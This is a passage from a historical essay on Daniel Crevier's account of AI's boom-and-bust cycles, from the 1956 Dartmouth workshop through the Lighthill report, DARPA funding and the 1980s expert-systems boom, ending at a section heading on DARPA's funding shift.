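# Daniel Crevier's account of AI's booms, busts and funding winters

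## The book and the early promise it starts from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. The field has had a name and a research community since 1956, and enthusiasm and funding for it have risen and fallen more than once since then. Researchers call a period when both fall sharply an "AI winter". In *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Crevier (1993) described the field's first decades as a cycle of promises, disappointments and lost funding, followed by a second, similar cycle. Many later accounts of AI's booms and busts draw on the book.

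Crevier, a Canadian born in 1947, took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974 and founded Coreco, an image-processing company, in 1979. When the book came out, he was also teaching at the University of Quebec's engineering school. He based the book mainly on interviews. The publisher's description lists five of the people he talked to: Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, who each led AI research at MIT, and Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, who each led it at what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

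Crevier argues that AI goes through a repeating cycle. Researchers get a program to do something striking on a small problem, they and their sponsors infer that large problems are within reach, and funding increases. When the large problems prove much harder, sponsors withdraw the money. He says this happened to the general-purpose programs of the 1960s and then, in the 1980s, to expert systems, which apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task. He allows that researchers learned something in between. Older researchers came to see during the 1970s that their schedule "had been way ahead of reality" (p. 144), and some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when the field began to recover. But at the end of that decade, he writes, the field was "older and wiser" and the intelligent machine looked no closer than it had ten years before (p. 196).

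Early reviewers differed over how detached Crevier was from his subject. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly compared the book to "a sermon preached to believers" and expected it to appeal mostly to AI's followers. Hilary Burton of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose review the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, thought "tumultuous" was the wrong adjective, because AI had so often failed to deliver that the general effect was "more disappointment than tumult". Burton did credit Crevier with knowing the people and understanding the technology. Igor Aleksander also reviewed the book in *Nature* ("Ambitious intentions"), as did William Sims Bainbridge in *Science* ("Grand Hopes") and, four years after publication, Paul McKevitt (1997) in the *British Journal for the History of Science*.

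### From Dartmouth to the blocks world

The main story begins in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory) and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had proposed a workshop to test the conjecture that people could describe learning and every other aspect of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. Crevier calls the meeting the generally recognised birthdate of the new science (p. 49). Judith Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, describes participants who came for a few days or only a few hours. The workshop produced no thinking machine, but the name "artificial intelligence" lasted, as did a circle of people who went on to run the field. Newell and Simon also had a working program to show, the Logic Theorist, which eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's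 *Principia Mathematica*.

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for the Dartmouth workshop, as a history column in Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, points out. The publisher's description confuses this with later government funding when it describes the Dartmouth scientists as already armed with "an infusion of government money". Large-scale government money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. According to Crevier (pp. 64–65), ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in June 1963 for a computing project that included Minsky and McCarthy's AI group, and then about $3 million a year until the 1970s. Carnegie and Stanford received similar grants (p. 94). J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, believed in funding "people,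 not projects", and the laboratories could largely follow their own interests.

Early AI researchers produced programs that startled people. In 1961 James Slagle, a student of Minsky's, wrote one that solved calculus problems. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems written in ordinary English. Many of these programs worked by search, trying one step, then another, and backing up at dead ends, much as a person might explore a maze. The number of possible paths grows rapidly with the length of the solution, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 possible three-step paths and ten billion ten-step paths. Programmers tried to limit the search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for discarding unpromising paths. These help a good deal on small problems but often not enough on large ones.

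In the late 1960s Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proposed that researchers work on microworlds, simplified settings such as a table of coloured blocks. The approach had a precedent in physics, where researchers had learned a great deal from frictionless planes. The best-known result was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that accepted English sentences about the blocks, planned how to move them and carried out the plan. But a microworld is easier for a program to handle because it has few objects, which leaves little to search, and because the programmer has written down every relevant fact beforehand, so the program needs no common sense.

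Crevier writes in his preface that the experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s were "fun to watch" but that their techniques were useful only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". This judgment is central to his account of the first boom. The demonstrations were genuine, but people misjudged what they were evidence of. A physicist who ignores friction can add it to the equations later, but nobody knew how to extend the blocks world to include the rest of the world.

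### How extravagant were the promises?

A boom-and-bust story needs inflated promises at the start, and the usual exhibits are a handful of forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, read several histories of AI, Crevier's among them, and tracked down the originals of many forecasts so as to read them in context. The main ones are these:

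| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion and writes music of real aesthetic value | 1967 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
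| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine that far surpasses any human intellect | 1984–2004 |

The third of Simon's 1957 forecasts, which he published with Newell the following year, was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, was more candid about his uncertainty. Between 1962 and 1970, he pushed back his central guess for roughly the same event by sixteen years.

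These statements caused offence at the time. Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, reports that the mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that Simon and Newell's paper was "magnificent" but was "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to warn society's intellectual leaders about developments only a decade away. Garvey thinks such promises worked as a tactic, drawing ARPA's attention and then its money. The link is plausible but loose, because Licklider, who gave out much of the early money, could pay for Simon's research without believing Simon's timetable. Licklider had published his own view in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much military thinking unaided before 1980, and he added that the period of partnership between people and computers before then might last ten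 years or 500.

The column in Communications of the ACM compares AI with other parts of computing that people also oversold, such as graphics, databases and scientific calculation. Results in those fields eventually caught up with the forecasts and passed them, but the methods AI researchers were then using did not deliver what Simon had promised.

Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" is the one most often held against him, but it reads differently in context. Histories commonly date it to 1965, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes its deadline five years earlier. In the same passage, Simon divides labour between people and machines by comparative advantage, the economist's rule that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts fifty times as fast as a man and drives an earthmover twice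 as fast. As long as machines are scarce, a firm gets more done with the machine on the accounts and the man on the earthmover. On this reasoning, Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on meeting the customer face to face.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant machines with general human intelligence. That is perhaps too generous, because comparative advantage only determines who will do the work, and Simon separately claimed, without qualification, that machines would be capable of all of it. The context does show that he wasn't predicting a world with no jobs left for people, as the sentence suggests when quoted alone.

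### The *Life* quotation

The table omits the most extreme forecast of the period because Minsky probably never made it. On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach called "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius within months of starting to educate itself. According to Darrach, other researchers found this a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

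Crevier reports the quotation (p. 96) but adds that Minsky vehemently denied saying it and issued a letter denouncing the article. His denial alone would be weak evidence, since the quotation embarrassed him, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in question, also disputed the article. He told Pamela McCorduck, whose *Machines Who Think* (1979) was the first popular history of the field, that his group was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him, and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, gathering rocks and bridging crevices, without a signal from Earth, but according to Crevier it "could barely negotiate straight corridors!"

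The three-to-eight-year forecast in the *Life* article should therefore not count as evidence of what Minsky believed. But his own 1967 book contains a forecast of "within a generation", which was still far too soon for the methods of the 1960s. Without the *Life* article, the founders no longer look ridiculous, but they still look overconfident by decades, which is enough for Crevier's argument.

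### Who believed it

A few famous forecasts cannot show what the field as a whole expected. Most early AI publications, as Muehlhauser notes, contain no timetable, and optimists have more reason than doubters to publish a date. The doubters included Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, who wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a panel in 1961 McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his sceptical picture of computers was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could read print faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole programme in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser, who had expected little from the report, judged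 its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct.

The closest thing to a count of researchers' predictions is a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later (the total is 101 because of rounding). The median respondent therefore expected such machines between 1992 and 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Darrach's report that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, and it suggests that Simon and Minsky held a minority view.

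The survey does not quite prove this. It came fifteen years after Simon's talk, when several deadlines had already passed, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1962. Nobody asked them how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey, so the only evidence from the height of the enthusiasm is what individuals said.

### A history told by insiders

Garvey complains that AI insiders and developers have written most of the field's history, usually from a narrowly American perspective, and lists Crevier's book as an example. The charge partly fits, because Crevier had a company in the field and all five interviewees whom the publisher names made their careers at MIT or Carnegie Mellon, two of the laboratories that ARPA treated best. But Crevier was also willing to criticize the field. He disputed inflated claims about the robot Shakey, and he gave Dreyfus a good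 deal of credit at a time when McCorduck's history left readers with the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed crank. Garvey's own essay is also about AI in the United States, and he relies on Crevier's interviews to explain how the laboratories lost their ARPA money in the early 1970s.

The bigger problem with an inside view is probably what it leaves out, because the historian chooses what to ask and what to keep. Newell and Simon developed the Logic Theorist at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute and a centre of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run armies and firms. Simon delivered his 1957 forecasts to the Operations Research Society of America. J. C. Shaw, who wrote the program with them, told McCorduck in 1975 that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research. She had the remark on tape but made almost nothing of it, because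 she wanted to tell a story about an ancient dream of thinking machines.

Interviews are often the best source for motives, quarrels and the mood of a laboratory, but they are much worse for what somebody expected decades earlier. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, by which time the early deadlines had passed. Memory is also a poor guide to funding, because a researcher who accurately remembers losing a grant is in no position to know what ARPA was spending on AI elsewhere that year.

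## The cuts of the 1970s and whether they made a winter

Machine translation lost its funding first. American military and intelligence agencies had paid for it since the mid-1950s so that they could read Russian documents without waiting for translators. In 1964 the government set up a committee to judge the results. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, the sceptic who had asked McCarthy and Minsky how long he would have to wait. The committee reported in 1966 that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. It also found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The committee still recommended research on linguistics and on aids for human translators, but the money for machine translation dried up. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Muehlhauser quotes, date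 AI's "dose of reality" from 1966.

Those cuts affected only one application. The case for a general bust is that in the early 1970s the main sponsors in the United States and Britain compared AI's results with its promises and withdrew their support. Crevier cites a witness who says that officials at DARPA, formerly ARPA, did so deliberately, and a document supports the claim about Britain.

### The Lighthill report

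James Lighthill's survey of AI is usually called the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The Science Research Council, the main funder of research in British universities, commissioned it, though some accounts say Parliament did. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. He spent thirty-nine working days on the report, charged £491.40 and finished in July 1972.

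The council had a practical decision to make. The two main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers, and Edinburgh's researchers were quarrelling over administration and machine time, as the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025). The council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view, but Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM. He writes that the council wanted grounds for taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill's report is therefore poor evidence of what a neutral observer would have concluded in 1972, although its arguments can be judged separately from its origins.

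Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks. Category C used computers to model the brain and mind. Category B, which he called "building robots", was a bridge between the two. It covered any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, such as one that played chess or stacked blocks on an imaginary table. He found some respectable work in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for. He found so little in B that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

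Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He meant how quickly the possible combinations multiply as a program's store of knowledge grows. Suppose a program holds ten facts and must find which of them together answer a question. Each fact is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible groups. With twenty facts there are about a million, and with forty about a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time. Lighthill concluded that in theorem proving the explosion had rapidly cancelled out the benefits of better machines.

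The programs that escaped the combinatorial explosion did so because people had given them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He saw this reliance on human knowledge as a setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, since much of the intelligence came from the programmers and chemists. He praised Winograd's SHRDLU in a postscript, but added that one success did not mean more would follow.

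Lighthill also gives evidence that the overclaiming had continued. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. These letters date from the time, unlike recollections in later interviews. They don't show how common such views were, and Lighthill wrote that most researchers expected less than the published predictions claimed.

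### The replies, and what happened in Britain

The council published the report with comments from four scientists. Michie defended Edinburgh's work and asked for more money for computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same department, largely sided with Lighthill and proposed the name "cognitive science" for the kind of research he thought worthwhile. In 1973 the BBC televised a debate titled "The general purpose robot is a mirage" at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh three years earlier.

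McCarthy set out his objections at more length in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* (1974). His main complaint was that Lighthill's categories left out AI's central purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results were useful or resembled a brain. Chess, for instance, requires looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy also thought some of Lighthill's comparisons were unfair. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering could already land an aircraft automatically, and McCarthy replied that this worked on a clear runway with radio signals, but that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI.

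McCarthy said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning" and that heuristics existed to reduce it. He was right that they had known about it, but that didn't mean they had overcome it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about what general-purpose heuristics could do.

The section of McCarthy's review headed "Did We Deserve It?" is the most useful for testing Crevier's account. In it, McCarthy complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned. He said that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published dated predictions that turned out to be wrong, and that AI research had been "only moderately successful". Because McCarthy was defending the field against an attack on its funding,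 these admissions carry more weight than Lighthill's criticisms.

The report's effect on British AI is hard to measure. Bushell writes that funding for basic research "dried up quickly". Russell and Norvig say that the government ended support in all but two universities, while others put the number at three. The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a loss of confidence among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued during that time, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a review in September 1982.

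Lighthill saw the outcome differently. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because the university could sideline Michie. The claim is somewhat plausible, given how badly the department had been getting on. But a month earlier two advisers, one of whom had broadly endorsed the report in 1973, had recommended a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", which suggests that Edinburgh had been short of both.

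### DARPA changes its terms

DARPA began to tighten its easy terms for funding American AI in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. That year Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office and gave AI its own formal programme. Managers now had to justify AI as a visible budget item to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress, and they asked researchers for interim reports and tangible results.

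On November 19, 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh places a similar restriction on the agency in 1973.) The amendment came out of the Vietnam War and a worry that the military had too much power over university science. It applied to all the department's basic research, and Congress would have had the same reasons to pass it if every AI program had worked. Some of the money moved to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, which took over several of the department's basic programmes in computer science.

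The Lighthill report may have added to the pressure. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the home of Shakey. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel said in 1988 that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". At the time of the report, Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten other American researchers were concerned enough to send a letter of protest to the head of the British council.

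The best-known story of DARPA losing patience is about speech recognition. In the popular version, DARPA was paying Carnegie Mellon $3 million a year and expected a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. When DARPA discovered that the system understood English only if the words were spoken in a particular order, it felt cheated and cancelled the contract in 1974.

The National Research Council gives a different account. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a committee under Pierce. He wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. The $3 million a year paid for the whole programme, which had five main groups and ran for its full five years. Carnegie Mellon's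 HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, so people could disagree about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA declined to fund the five-year sequel Roberts had planned.

The complaint about word order has some basis, because much of HARPY's performance came from information about possible sentences that its builders had put in beforehand. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives "but that wasn't enough to save it". This was a loss for the researchers, who had hoped for another five years. But DARPA did not cancel the project in 1974, and it committed about $15 million to speech in the years when AI is supposed to have run out of money. Each year's budget was about four times what Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, had set aside for AI in the 1960s, or at least double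 after inflation.

### "Taught a lesson"

On DARPA, Crevier quotes Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s (p. 117). Moravec described researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". A laboratory promised DARPA too much and delivered considerably less. When it next applied for money, its researchers felt they could not promise less than the first time, so they promised more. Eventually, Moravec said, people at DARPA decided that some researchers would be "taught a lesson" by having contracts worth two million dollars a year "cut to almost nothing".

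The first half of this testimony describes how each missed target leads to a bigger promise, which would make overclaiming worse over time, whereas ordinary overconfidence should shrink as deadlines pass. Lighthill's letters from 1972 and McCarthy's complaint about general schemes fit this pattern of growing promises, though neither concerns grant proposals to DARPA.

The half about money is weaker, because Moravec was reporting what other people had said. The National Research Council says that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". But the Council also relied largely on interviews and published accounts, and its year-by-year budget tables begin only in 1984, too late to settle the matter. Both accounts may be right if DARPA cut particular projects severely but kept each university's total fairly steady. Moravec worked on robots, and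 the Council also reports cuts in robotics.

### The case against a winter

Haigh looked at membership in SIGART, the AI special interest group of the computing society ACM, rather than at funding. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what is usually called the first AI winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing does not explain the increase. In 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

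Other evidence also suggests that interest in AI grew in the 1970s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print during the decade, after a pause in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age. In a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. The number of potential readers also grew, as American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 2,388 to 15,121 a year over the decade.

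The membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI was growing. They are much weaker evidence of how many people had paid work in the field, because joining a society is much easier than getting a grant, and AI's following included people in other fields who merely thought the subject might be relevant to them. The figures also don't measure how much money researchers had.

In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes". That period includes nearly all of the first winter, which is usually dated 1974 to 1980. He says the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson is an insider too, but he worked at SRI, which had lost robotics money, so he was not simply generalising from his own laboratory's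 good fortune. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered finding AI there in "explosive growth" and noticing the difficulties only a few years later.

### Money and people

Much of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at the researchers DARPA funded or at the size of the whole field. DARPA gave most of its AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and SRI, and a change in its terms mattered enormously to the people who worked there. They were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches, write memoirs and sit for interviews, so a historian who relied on them would have heard a good deal about DARPA. Meanwhile AI was spreading through universities that had never received a large DARPA grant and so had none to lose. An international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people, although the same four institutions still dominated the programme.

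Judged by funding, Crevier's pattern of promise, disappointment and withdrawal fits machine translation and, with some allowance for the quarrels at Edinburgh, Britain. It partly fits robotics at SRI, where the Mansfield Amendment also played a part. Russell and Norvig add neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, whose funding dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert published a book on the networks' limits in 1969. For the three favoured universities, the evidence supports only the smaller claim that DARPA kept paying but wanted more in return. That was still a serious change for people used to choosing their own problems, and it may be what some of them remembered as a collapse.

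Judged by the number of people in the field, AI had no bust in the 1970s. If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, the United States did not have one in that decade, and nobody used the phrase until 1984. Britain came closer, because AI there lost funding and official confidence for most of a decade. But SIGART's growth does not contradict Crevier's judgment that the intelligent machine seemed no nearer in 1980 than in 1970, since more people working on a problem does not mean they made progress. McCarthy's review shows that one of the field's founders already thought in 1974 that progress had been modest.

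## The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Lighthill had criticized DENDRAL because much of its intelligence came from chemists and programmers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who led the work on it, had already drawn the opposite lesson. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces what Feigenbaum called "the knowledge principle" to a 1968 paper. He held that a program's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge. If so, researchers could avoid much of the combinatorial explosion by writing down what specialists knew about one narrow subject at a time, an approach companies were willing to pay for.

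### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules about a subject, and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Because the two are separate, programmers can take out the rules and reuse the engine. Feigenbaum's group removed the rules from MYCIN, its program for diagnosing blood infections, to make EMYCIN, a "shell" that a customer could fill with rules about another subject.

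Suppose a computer maker wants a program to complete its customers' orders, and its engineers supply three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller needs a slot and the main cabinet is full, add an expansion cabinet.
3. If an expansion cabinet has no power supply, add one.

A customer orders a disk drive and enough other parts to fill the main cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller needs a slot, so rule 2 now applies and the engine adds an expansion cabinet. Rule 3 then applies, and the engine adds a power supply. No rule applies after that, so it stops. No single rule connects disk drives with power supplies, but the engine linked them by chaining the rules it had. This is forward chaining, which works from known facts to a conclusion. An engine can also chain backward, starting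 from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looking for facts that would establish it.

Knowledge engineers, who write the rules, begin by interviewing specialists. They then run the program on test cases and look for mistakes. If the program above sells a second expansion cabinet to a customer who already has a half-empty one, the knowledge engineer traces the mistake back to rule 2, asks the specialist what she would have done, and rewrites the rule. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. But collecting them was slow. MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years, or about 24 per person per year.

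### XCON and its savings

XCON, originally called R1, was the program that persuaded companies. Digital Equipment Corporation built its VAX computers to order from tens of thousands of possible parts, and somebody had to check that each order would make a working machine. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version, which had 480 rules, in 1980. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%.

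According to a widely repeated account, XCON saved Digital $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year. Roland and Shiman instead report a company estimate of $40 million a year by the middle of the decade. Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s that Digital boasted of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system combined. For XCON alone, both Middlesex University and Time magazine's *Technology* give $25 million a year.

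The yearly figures are better supported, and they are compatible if the companion system accounted for the difference. The six-year total may be a garbled version of the yearly one. But the yearly figures probably all come from Digital's own estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it might seem. The safest statement is that Digital believed XCON was saving it about $25 million a year, and somewhat more with the companion system.

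### Money from companies and governments

Other companies wanted the same result. By a common estimate, corporations were spending over $1 billion a year on AI by 1985, most of it on in-house departments. In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Employers offered graduate students $30,000 salaries to leave their courses. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and John McDermott founded one. Two more companies came out of MIT to sell Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main American AI programming language.

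Governments also put money into the field, largely because of Japan. In 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was to produce computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain launched the Alvey programme, which restored large-scale public funding for AI there, and the European Community started ESPRIT.

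DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of research, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would want to see machines. The plan therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. All three needed expert systems. Annual support for the AI work was to rise from $14 million to $44 million.

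DARPA's planners expected faster computers to remove the main obstacle. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second, and the plan called for 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The speed target was reasonable for engineers, but at the pace MYCIN's rules were written, one person would have needed more than 1,200 years to write 30,000. DARPA hoped to shorten the work with a general-purpose shell that could serve any application, and it hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young firms with ties to Feigenbaum, to build one. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's version arrived late and lacked promised features, and IntelliCorp's researchers each solved a piece of the problem but never got the pieces to work together.

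### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the boom might end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and John McDermott, the designer of XCON, was one of the speakers.

Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, so he did not claim to have invented the phrase. He said he thought neither this outcome nor a milder version was very likely.

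Crevier describes the meeting's warning of a chain reaction (p. 203), in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Some later accounts attribute the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, others to Schank and John McDermott. The transcript supports neither pairing, since Minsky was not on the panel and John McDermott argued against the idea. He doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support and thought they would become better informed instead.

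Schank, who worked at Yale on getting computers to understand language, feared a chain reaction, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" to it. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and he worried that when these groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. None of the panellists described Crevier's version, though someone may have done so elsewhere at the conference.

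The audience's questions show how little evidence supported the boom. One person asked for an example of a successful expert system from the previous five years other than R1 and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several but did not know how much money the ones outside Digital were saving. A man from a large corporation said his AI group was already trying to stop using the term "AI". Another questioner recalled DARPA's retreat from speech research in the 1970s and asked whether it could happen again. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI at DARPA, said the chances were "nil".

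### Cheaper computers

The market for Lisp machines failed first. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp well enough that few customers needed a special machine. Crevier writes that an industry worth half a billion dollars was replaced in a single year (pp. 209–210).

This was a bust for the manufacturers and their investors, but it is poor evidence that AI had failed. Customers who moved from Lisp machines to cheaper workstations could keep their programs, and workstations would have undercut the Lisp machines even if every expert system had worked perfectly. Some customers also wanted to drop Lisp itself. General Motors, which had invested in Teknowledge, insisted that the firm write its expert systems in C, an ordinary programming language.

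### The cost of keeping rules up to date

Expert systems themselves were brittle. An unusual case could produce an absurd answer because the program had no general knowledge to check it against. The systems also needed constant revision, since every new product from Digital could make old rules wrong, and changing one rule could break others that depended on its results.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. XCON's original 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs that might affect each other. With 10,000 rules, a size DARPA was still aiming for in 1987, there are about 50 million. The rules in most pairs don't affect each other, but a programmer making a change has to know which ones do. In this sense, expert systems had moved part of the combinatorial explosion from the computer's search to the programmer's work. Digital's retrospective, *Expert systems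 for configuration at Digital*, cites a 1987 conference paper about XCON on "coping with the problems of a very large rulebase".

By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, a generous guess when firms were recruiting students with offers of $30,000, the total was about $6 million a year. The savings are disputed. That total would have consumed nearly all of them under the estimate that spreads the savings over six years, but only a modest part of $25 million or $40 million a year. The annual figures are better supported, so XCON probably still paid for itself.

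Most companies did not have Digital's volume of orders or its staff. They had bought software to replace scarce experts but, as Haigh points out, had to hire new experts to maintain it. The boom had made those new experts expensive. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and start-ups at about this time but became standard in business. Small expert systems could still be worthwhile. An executive at the chemical company Du Pont said that the seventy the company used routinely had returned, on average, seven times their cost.

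### DARPA moves its money

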